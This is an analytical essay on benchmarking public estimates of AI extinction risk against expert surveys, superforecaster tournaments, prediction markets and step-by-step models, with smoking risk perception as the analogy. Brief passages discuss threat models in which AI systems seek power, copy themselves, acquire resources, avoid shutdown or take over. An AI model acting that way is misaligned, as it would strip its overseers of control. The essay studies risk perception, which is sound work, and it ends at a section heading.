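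Dividing one answer by the other can understate how dangerous people think smoking is. Nobody can say that more than 1,000 out of 1,000 smokers will get lung cancer, so anyone who answers 150 or more for nonsmokers can't reach a relative risk of 7. In 2000, at least 44% of respondents gave such an answer. The researchers expected people to inflate both answers and reasoned that dividing would remove most of the inflation. That works if people multiply both numbers by the same factor, but not if they add a similar amount to each. Adding 100 to the true counts of 4 and 30 gives 104 and 130, a relative risk of only 1.25, though the person answering may simply be bad at small numbers.

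This can't be the whole explanation. By 2009 only about 28% of current and former smokers gave numbers above 150 for nonsmokers, yet 77% still gave answers that implied a relative risk below 7. Weinstein and his colleagues also got answers that were too low when they asked smokers to compare the risks directly. People who say 500 to mean "no idea" don't explain the low answers either. Leaving out everyone who gave that answer to either question in 2000 raised the median relative risk only to 3.5.

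### The measure people act on

Krosnick and his colleagues argue that one way to choose between the measures is to find out which one drives people's decisions about smoking. They compared current and former smokers with a statistical model that included both perceived relative risk and perceived attributable risk. In the 2000 survey, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of perceived relative risk was associated with a 13.8-point higher chance of having quit, while the same move in perceived attributable risk was associated with a difference of 0.3 points. In a second model, which included relative and absolute risk, again only relative risk predicted quitting.

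Relative risk improved the prediction by 18.4 points in 2006 and 15.4 in 2009, compared with 1.6 and 6.6 for attributable risk. Because attributable risk improved the prediction in 2009, the paper's claim that the later surveys replicated the result is slightly overstated, but relative risk was the better predictor in every survey.

The surveys can't show that the beliefs caused anyone to quit. They measured beliefs only once, after the former smokers had stopped, and people may adjust their beliefs to fit what they have done, as the researchers acknowledge. Schooling could produce the same pattern, because better-educated smokers quit more often and may also be more likely to give a small number for nonsmokers, which makes the ratio large. A study that recorded smokers' beliefs and then followed them for several years would at least show whether the beliefs came before quitting. A trial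 that gave random groups different risk figures would be better still.

Even if people do act on relative risk, it may not be the right measure to judge them by. Something that raises the chance of a disease from one in a million to two in a million has a relative risk of 2, and so does something that raises it from 20% to 40%. People need the attributable risk to know which of them to worry about. Krosnick and his colleagues cite an experiment by Malenka and colleagues, who asked people to choose between two medicines for an imaginary disease. One was described as cutting the risk of dying by 80%, and the other as preventing 8 deaths per 100 people. The two descriptions were equivalent, but most people preferred the first. Krosnick and his colleagues take this as a sign that people naturally think in relative terms, but it is equally a sign that relative figures mislead them.

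### The benchmark moves too

The 3% benchmark is for British men who stop smoking at about 40. In *Smoking, smoking cessation, and lung cancer in the UK since 1950*, Peto, Darby and colleagues (2000) combined national death rates with a study in southwest England of 982 lung cancer patients and 3,185 other people. They calculated the chance of dying of lung cancer by age 75, assuming nothing else killed the person first. The attributable and relative risks below are calculated from their figures.

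| Men, at 1990 UK death rates | Absolute risk by 75 | Attributable risk (points) | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smoked | 0.44% | – | 1 |
| Stopped at about 30 | 1.7% | 1.3 | 4 |
| Stopped at about 40 | 3.0% | 2.6 | 7 |
| Stopped at about 50 | 6.0% | 5.6 | 14 |
| Stopped at about 60 | 9.9% | 9.5 | 23 |
| Still smoking | 15.9% | 15.5 | 36 |

An estimate that 10 in 100 male smokers die of lung cancer by age 75 is about right for men who stop smoking at 60, three times too high for those who stop at 40, and too low for those who never stop.

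The figure also depends on how much people smoke, their sex, the year and the country. Men who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day had a risk of 24.4%, and women who kept smoking had a risk of 9.5%. At 1950 death rates, the risk for male smokers was only about 6%, mainly because few older smokers then had smoked heavily all their adult lives. *The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers* (Crispo, Brennan and colleagues, 2004) put the risk of getting lung cancer by 75 at 15.7% for men who kept smoking in Britain but 6.6% in Sweden. A later starting age didn't fully explain the difference.

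The relative risk is the least stable of the three measures because it depends on a very small number. Only three of the 667 men with lung cancer in the English study had never smoked. Peto and colleagues judged the resulting 0.2% risk for nonsmokers unreliable, so they used a figure from a study of a million Americans. If they had kept 0.2%, the relative risk for men who stopped at 40 would have been 15 instead of 7, but the absolute risk would still have been 3%.

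Krosnick's benchmark is the risk of British men dying of lung cancer by 75, but his question was about Americans of both sexes getting it at any age. About three quarters of patients die of the disease within thirteen years, so a 3% death rate means roughly 4% get it, and cases after 75 would add more. These differences don't bring the benchmark near the typical respondent's answer of 50%. A misreading would matter more, because someone who didn't notice that the imaginary smokers stopped at 40, and pictured men who smoked for life, should have said about 16%. By that benchmark, 50% is three times too high rather than 17 times, but a relative risk of 2.5 is even further below the truth.

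### What a claim about AI must fix

"The risk of AI" is much vaguer than "the risk of smoking". Before anyone can call an estimate of it too high or too low, they have to settle at least these points:

- What is the harm? It could be human extinction, the death of a large part of humanity, people losing control of AI systems, job losses, or harm to the person answering.
- By what date?
- Does the estimate take for granted that someone builds advanced AI, or does it include the chance that nobody does?
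- What would happen without AI?

The harms overlap but aren't the same. Extinction is a form of mass death, so it can't be more likely than mass death. People could lose control of AI and survive, and someone could use AI to kill millions without anyone losing control of it. The median of 5% in the AI Impacts survey covers a permanent loss of power as well as extinction, so the same researchers, if consistent, would give extinction alone the same probability or a lower one. A critic who compares that 5% with the public's estimates of extinction alone is therefore more likely to find that the public underestimates the risk.

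For some risks, it matters whether people are judging the risk to themselves or to people in general. A smoker can believe that smoking is dangerous and still expect to escape harm, whereas extinction would kill everyone alive at the time. Job loss is more like smoking. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whether advances in AI were likely to lead to "a decrease in the number of job opportunities". Someone could say yes and still think their own job is safe. They could also have in mind a loss of 1% of jobs or of half of them.

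People who agree about a risk can appear to disagree if their estimates cover different periods. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI in any given decade, provided that humanity has survived until then. That implies a 41% chance over 50 years and 65% over a century. If she gives a pollster the 65% figure and a journalist compares it with a researcher's estimate of 10% within ten years, she looks more than six times too pessimistic, though she and the researcher may agree completely. The risk may not be constant, so nobody can convert an estimate from one period to another without a theory of how the risk changes.

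The third point on the list corresponds to the difference between a smoker's risk of lung cancer and a randomly chosen American's. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050 at 5%. One is sure that advanced AI will exist by then and thinks it 5% likely to kill everyone. The other thinks it has a 10% chance of existing by then and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. A pollster who asks "if advanced AI is built, how likely is it to cause human extinction by 2050?" will get 5% from one and 50% from the other. Forecasts can also depend on what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. Someone who expects governments to impose strict safety rules could reasonably give a lower figure than someone who expects them to do nothing.

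How likely a harm would be without AI matters much more for some harms than for others. Suppose the chance of extinction this century is 5% with AI, and would be 1% without it because of dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. The attributable risk is 4 percentage points and the relative risk is 5. If the chance without AI were 0.1%, the attributable risk would be 4.9 points, but the relative risk would be 50. Relative risk is therefore a poor measure for extinction, for the same reason that it was unstable in the English smoking study. Absolute and attributable risk will be close as long as the other dangers are small, unless AI also removes some of them, for example by helping to stop pandemics.

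A person's total risk of losing her job can be much larger than the risk AI adds, because people also lose jobs for other reasons. Suppose a clerk has a 20% chance of losing her job in the next five years, and would have had a 15% chance without AI. If a pollster asks how likely she is to lose her job and she says 20%, she is right. A critic who compares her answer with an economist's estimate that AI adds 5 percentage points will wrongly conclude that she overestimates the risk fourfold.

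Krosnick's pair of questions suggests guarding against this by also asking people about the world without AI. Someone who gives a 20% chance of extinction this century with AI and 15% without it thinks the danger to humanity is high in general, or finds small percentages difficult, but doesn't think AI makes a great difference.

### What the polls of autumn 2026 measured

The most widely quoted poll after Coxon's resignation was Politico's, which the London firm Public First ran online from 13 to 15 September with 2,064 American adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Together these make 63%, which headlines reported as "two thirds". Landymore reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none,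 which leaves 15% who presumably didn't know or didn't answer.

This is a rough measure of likelihood, which most of the polls don't provide. But it covers the chance that AI might "eventually" destroy humanity, with no date given, so nobody can compare it with a forecast for the next decade. There is also no agreed probability at which a risk becomes "significant". One person might call a 2% chance of extinction significant because of what is at stake, while another might reserve the word for a 30% chance.

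The 17% who answered "almost certain" come closest to overestimating the risk, because "almost certain" means a probability well above 5%. But the word "could" makes even their answer ambiguous. Someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity, meaning that it is possible, and still think that it very probably won't. If the 17% meant that it will, their estimate is far above the typical researcher's in the AI Impacts survey. To show that they are wrong, a critic would still need a benchmark for extinction at any time in the future.

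Researchers can compare the poll with a later one that uses the same wording, or compare groups of respondents within it. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Extinction is the same event for both groups, so if they gave different probabilities for it, at most one could match the benchmark, whereas heavy and light smokers can give different answers about their own risk and both be right. But the two groups of voters may just use "moderate" differently.

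Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Nobody can turn these figures into probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might be less concerned than someone who puts it at 1%, perhaps because the first person thinks nothing can be done. "Could potentially threaten" is also a very low bar, since it includes threats that people overcome.

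The same poll shows why it matters to name both the harm and its cause. Asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A forecast that covers only AI escaping human control leaves out what worries the larger group more. Quinnipiac also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That prediction is about everyday effects rather than extinction, so it is best compared with evidence on jobs, scams or schoolwork.

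CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is specific about the cause but not the severity of the harm, which could be anything from one person losing their savings to everybody dying. If small harms count, the true probability is close to 100%, and people who don't worry either underestimate it or don't think small harms are worth worrying about.

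Two YouGov polls have similar limits. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers over time, which is a good use of a question about concern. The share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The comparison doesn't show whether liberals were too calm in 2023 or are too worried now. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Slovic's objection about severity would apply here, because "serious" may describe how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, or both.

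Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report for the Associated Press on a poll it ran with the research organisation NORC. 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control. Neither result is an estimate of risk. People can think it extremely important that a nuclear power station doesn't melt down while believing it almost certainly won't. They can also want slower development because they worry about their jobs, without ever thinking about extinction.

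Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told reporters that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own. In the longer version of the story, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), he also mentions the film *Terminator*, where "the robots came back and killed everybody". His answer to the pollsters could reflect either fear or both. Fortune also reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older. Both groups could be judging the risk correctly, since a 25-year-old is much more likely than a 75-year-old to be alive for a harm that arrives in 2070.

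People can think an AI risk is likely without making it a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll from before the September alarm in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A critic could cite the 27% to say that the public is alarmed, or the 6% to say that it is complacent. The title also weakens "likely" to "could", and a voter who gives extinction a 1% chance would agree with "could" but not with "likely". In a different poll, reported by Android Central, 53% of Americans said it was somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity. Some people who would choose "somewhat likely" wouldn't say "likely", so the difference between the two results doesn't show that opinion changed.

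Pollsters can specify the harm and the time period in an ordinary survey. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults about AI, including the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50. Such answers can be compared with expert forecasts of extinction over the same periods.

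## Choose a benchmark when there is no observed rate

Krosnick and his colleagues could base their benchmark for smokers on death records, but a critic who calls an estimate of extinction by AI too high or too low has to take the benchmark from somebody's judgment. The critic could use the median answer of a group of experts, or that of superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Other options are the probability implied by a prediction market's price, or a model that breaks the catastrophe into steps and multiplies their probabilities.

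### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, compared forecasts from 89 superforecasters with those from 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants made their forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so on the long-range questions the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted the other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for persuasive reasons.

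The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. A population below 5,000 counted as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause, and 9% and 20% for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

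Estimates varied far more within each group than between the groups. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and some answered exactly zero. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. A critic who cites 3% as the experts' view could have found an expert to support almost any other figure.

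Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after months of argument neither side had "materially moved the other's views". They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because the right answer wouldn't be known soon enough to embarrass them. They note as support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between short-run and long-run forecasts also has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable than people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

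The debate may also have been too shallow to change minds. Just over half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and some participants complained of hasty notes from teammates they knew only by username. So in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, in a project called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31 hours, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and half of those who lowered their estimates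 said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to the risk.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best one they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics didn't expect to learn much from the question because they thought a "yes" only about 1% likely, though a "yes" would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%.

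The two sides were much closer when asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%, so much of their disagreement is about when things might go wrong. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. Both are true, and no one has a rule for how much weight to give each.

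Superforecasters have the advantage of a track record, but they earned it on questions that were resolved within about two years. Accuracy on events with probabilities of 20% or 70% is little evidence that someone can tell 0.4% from 3%. Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The tournament's short-range questions don't show which group to trust either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, accuracy on the 38 questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk.

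The tournament produced one argument for the lower figures. Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. But the superforecasters did better at this because they were good at predicting one another, and both groups found the experts' answers about equally hard to predict. Members of a small community who have talked to each other for years could predict one another's answers well without knowing more about AI.

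The 0.38% and 3% forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance that cheap AI could replace human labour entirely by 2070 at 13%. When the organisers asked them to assume that this would happen, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Without the assumption, the same people's median for extinction by AI was 0.225%. The difference doesn't show that the assumption raised their estimate of AI risk, because the 1% covers extinction from any cause, and superforecasters' median for that was already 1%.

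### Surveys of AI researchers

A tournament can recruit only a few dozen specialists. AI Impacts went for numbers, and in 2023 wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 15% took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sets out how the question about extinction was worded. Each researcher got one of three versions at random:

- the chance that progress in AI will one day lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and severe loss of human power (median 5%)
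- the chance of the same outcome within the next 100 years (median 5%)
- the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing that outcome (median 10%).

These medians can't all be right. Extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI can't be likelier than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances in general, yet the median answer to the narrower question was twice as high. The versions were assigned at random, so the three groups should have held similar views. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Researchers also favour round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can make a median jump from 5% to 10%. Whatever the reason, a critic who takes a benchmark from this survey has to choose between the two figures, and that choice could determine whether the public is judged too worried.

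Some of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey objected to it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, told Scientific American that he declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from a "doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't say how extinction would happen. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. If researchers like Dietterich decline and more worried ones answer, the median estimate will be too high.

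Grace has a good reply to the suspicion that campaigners packed the survey. She says the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and only 10.3% said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest of theirs. Her best evidence is that researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%. But this also means the figure probably isn't the product of much analysis. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates, and accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for extinction and how much for disempowerment.

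O'Donovan and colleagues argue against asking researchers for probabilities, saying that it treats them as having "privileged access" to the future and hides how much they differ. The second objection is only partly fair, because the full set of answers shows how much people differ, although it doesn't show how firmly each person holds their number. O'Donovan's team instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, and existential risk got 3.4%.

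Narrow categories keep that share low. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately, though both are close to what AI Impacts asked about. Together the three come to at most 8.4%, slightly below misinformation, which ranked third with 8.8%. The answers also date from June and July 2024, nearly two years before the paper appeared. A smaller share of the people invited answered this survey than answered AI Impacts'. The reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who opened the questionnaire, but the final analysis used responses from 4,260 of the 99,516 people invited, or about 4%.

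The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The share of researchers who name a given worry could be a benchmark for the public's priorities if a pollster asked the public the same open question. If researchers have no special insight into the odds of catastrophe, their estimates can't show that the public has the odds wrong.

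### What might bias the experts

People who believe that AI could end humanity are more likely than others to make a career of studying that danger and to spend months in a tournament about it. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This selection effect is stronger in groups that form around the concern. People who attended a summit on existential security in February 2026 may know the arguments better than anyone, but they were there because they found those arguments persuasive. The median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

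Financial interests could bias estimates of AI risk in either direction. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect of people whose salaries depend on the technology. But calling AI extremely dangerous also advertises it as powerful, and researchers who study catastrophic risk need funders to believe the risk is real. Nobody can correct for these effects without knowing which is larger.

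Experts also read the same things. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%. An expert who reads that list and then says 3% may be adding little new information. If thirty experts got their views from the same two or three essays, their answers are closer to two or three independent estimates than to thirty.

These are good reasons to doubt the experts' figure, but a critic who rejects it still needs another benchmark for the public's estimate. Superforecasters don't solve this problem, since those in the XPT had the same reading list. Knowing the direction of the experts' bias would still be useful. If experts certainly exaggerated the risk and the public's estimate were higher still, the public would be exaggerating too. But if the public's estimate were lower than the experts', it could be too high, too low or correct.

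Karger argues that the figures are worth collecting because people who argue about AI policy already rely on some probability, usually without stating it. With published estimates, they can at least say whether they are more or less worried than the experts, and why. A benchmark doesn't have to be true to serve this modest purpose.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, for example $1, if an event happens. If a contract trades at 20 cents, traders collectively treat the event as about 20% likely. Anyone with better information can profit by trading on it, and people who bet their own money have a reason to think carefully. The price can change within minutes of relevant news.

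The mechanism fails for extinction because no one would be left to collect. Even a trader who is sure that AI will kill everyone has no reason to buy a contract that pays out if it does, so the price should stay close to zero whatever traders believe.

A smaller catastrophe would leave survivors who could collect on a bet, but perhaps not for decades. Suppose a contract on an AI catastrophe by 2100 costs 5 cents, and a trader is certain that the catastrophe won't happen. She can bet against it by paying 95 cents now to receive $1 in 74 years, a return of about 0.07% a year. A savings account would pay more, so she doesn't make the bet, which would have helped lower a price she thinks is too high.

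Pessimists can be paid in advance instead. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years could borrow money now and promise to repay it with extra interest if everyone is still alive. Since she might never have to repay, she should accept up to about 1.1 percentage points of extra interest a year. A lender who puts the risk at 1% needs only 0.1 points extra to break even. They could agree on a rate in between, but the gap is only about one point a year. Lenders routinely charge more than that to borrowers they don't trust, so an observer would learn more from the interest rate about the borrower's credit than about extinction risk.

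Markets make more sense as a benchmark for nearer and smaller events, such as whether a government will block the release of an AI system by 2030, but they can't provide one for extinction.

### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the best-known model of this type in 2021. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and divided the path into six steps:

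| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% |
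| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. A reader who disagrees can say which step is wrong, which is impossible with a bare 5% from a survey. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues had the same aim in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers would change the participants' views on whether AI will cause extinction.

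However, small changes in the probabilities change the product a lot. The result is 12% if the first five are each 10 percentage points higher and 1.8% if they are each 10 points lower. Yet hardly anyone could defend choosing 65% over 55% for the first step. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

A model with many steps will also tend to produce a low figure, because people are reluctant to call any step 99% likely. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall probability of about 11%. Each chain covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's chain leaves out people using AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, so an estimate for all AI risks would have to add the other routes.

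Marcus's argument in the first section, which sets out four conditions for AI to kill everyone by 2030, is a model of this sort without the numbers. If each condition had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the overall chance would be about 6%. At 10% each, it would be 1 in 10,000. Marcus gets his near-zero answer mainly by rejecting the first condition for the near future, so someone who disagreed with him only about that condition could still be alarmed. A model like this is useful for finding a disagreement, but its figures are still one person's judgments, so it doesn't provide a benchmark independent of the experts.

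### Newer estimates, and how quickly they move

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises the newest figures on catastrophe, which come from a survey of 19 May to 10 June 2026. The organisers asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, with separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

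| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progresses slowly | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progresses rapidly | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't for extinction, but they set an upper limit on what the same expert could consistently say about it.

Another panel seems far more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. But "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, so losses can reach $100 billion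 in five years without a single dramatic event. The panel's 10% is therefore not a benchmark for the public's estimates of extinction, because financial losses alone could count as catastrophic.

Expert opinion can also change between the day a pollster questions the public and the day a critic looks up the benchmark. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that makes human software engineers dispensable from late 2029 to mid-2028. In mid-August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident".

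Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

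These forecasts, by people who already expected fast progress, are about when AI will reach certain abilities, not about the risk of extinction. But the timing affects the risk. Suppose an expert in June thought that rapid progress had a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance, and accepted the panel's median estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, which were 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Her overall estimate would be 3.6%. If METR's report persuaded her that the chances were the other way round, her estimate would rise to 8.4%, though she hadn't changed her mind about how dangerous either kind of progress is. Judged against her estimates, a member of the public who said 7% throughout would have overestimated the risk almost twofold in June and slightly underestimated it in November.

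Not everyone moved as far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's report, covers both the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and the many people who remain sceptical. A larger panel also shifts more slowly than a few bloggers do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" in 2040 rose from 38% to 53% in about a year. That is still a large change, and it happened before METR's report. A verdict on the public should therefore give the date of its benchmark, which should be as close as possible to the date of the poll.

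### Waiting for the answer

Survival until 2100 would do little to show which of the XPT's two groups gave the better estimate, just as ten years of survival would do little to separate estimates of 5% and 10%. The experts' median implies a 97% chance that AI won't have caused extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' median implies 99.6%. If it hasn't, the likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities the two groups gave to that outcome, is 0.97 to 0.996. After more than 70 years, someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible should favour the superforecasters' by only 50.7% to 49.3%.

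Extinction would be much better evidence. It would favour the experts by 3 to 0.38, or about eight to one.

To tell which figure is right by counting, as epidemiologists did with smokers, a researcher would need many comparable cases. With 200 independent civilisations that each built AI in circumstances like ours, about six would go extinct if the experts were right, and probably one or none if the superforecasters were right. A researcher who sided with the experts whenever at least three went extinct, and with the superforecasters otherwise, would be wrong roughly one time in 20, whichever group was right. With only 20 civilisations, there would most likely be no extinctions even if the experts were right.

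Smaller harms will provide evidence sooner, because AI accidents and attacks can happen more than once. But that evidence tests beliefs about those harms, and the sceptics and the worried experts disagree about how much a run of accidents should change someone's estimate of extinction risk.

### State a range

No single figure deserves to be the benchmark, so the defensible approach is to state a range of benchmarks and call the public wrong only if its estimate falls outside that range. For smoking, where the evidence is good, the public's answer of 43 lung cancers per 100 smokers is above even the 24% risk for the heaviest-smoking men, so Viscusi was justified in calling it too high. For deaths from all smoking-related diseases, the range ran up to about half, and the public's answers of 50 to 54 per 100 were at its edge. The conclusion in that case should have been that nobody had shown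 the public to be wrong.

The main candidates for AI are these:

| Who | When | Harm | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same, through loss of control | No date | 10% |
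| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | Death of more than 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |

Only the first two rows are for extinction by 2100, and they are four years old. Using the last row as a ceiling gives a range of 0.38% to 10%. The low end is probably out of date, because the superforecasters who produced it doubted that very powerful AI would arrive soon, but keeping it makes the test more cautious. By this test, a public median of 5% for extinction by 2100 wouldn't be an error, 40% would be an overestimate, and 1 in 100,000 would be an underestimate.

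A critic could abuse the rule by choosing who gets into the range. Including one person who is certain of doom and another who thinks it impossible would make every answer acceptable. Leaving out the superforecasters would make a public median of 1% look like an underestimate. So the critic should decide who qualifies before looking at the public's answers. A reasonable condition is that the organisers chose a group's members for something other than their opinion of the risk. That excludes the summit attendees, whose estimate was 25%, and both sides of the 22-person project, whose organisers picked people because they disagreed about the risk. It arguably casts some doubt on including the XPT's experts as well.

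The rule will often give no verdict on extinction, because the top of the range is 26 times the bottom and most answers fall inside it. It is more likely to give one when the two candidate benchmarks are closer together. The 2026 panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public's estimate was 35%, far below both, so by this test the public underestimates the risk.

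## Ask so that the form does not make the answer

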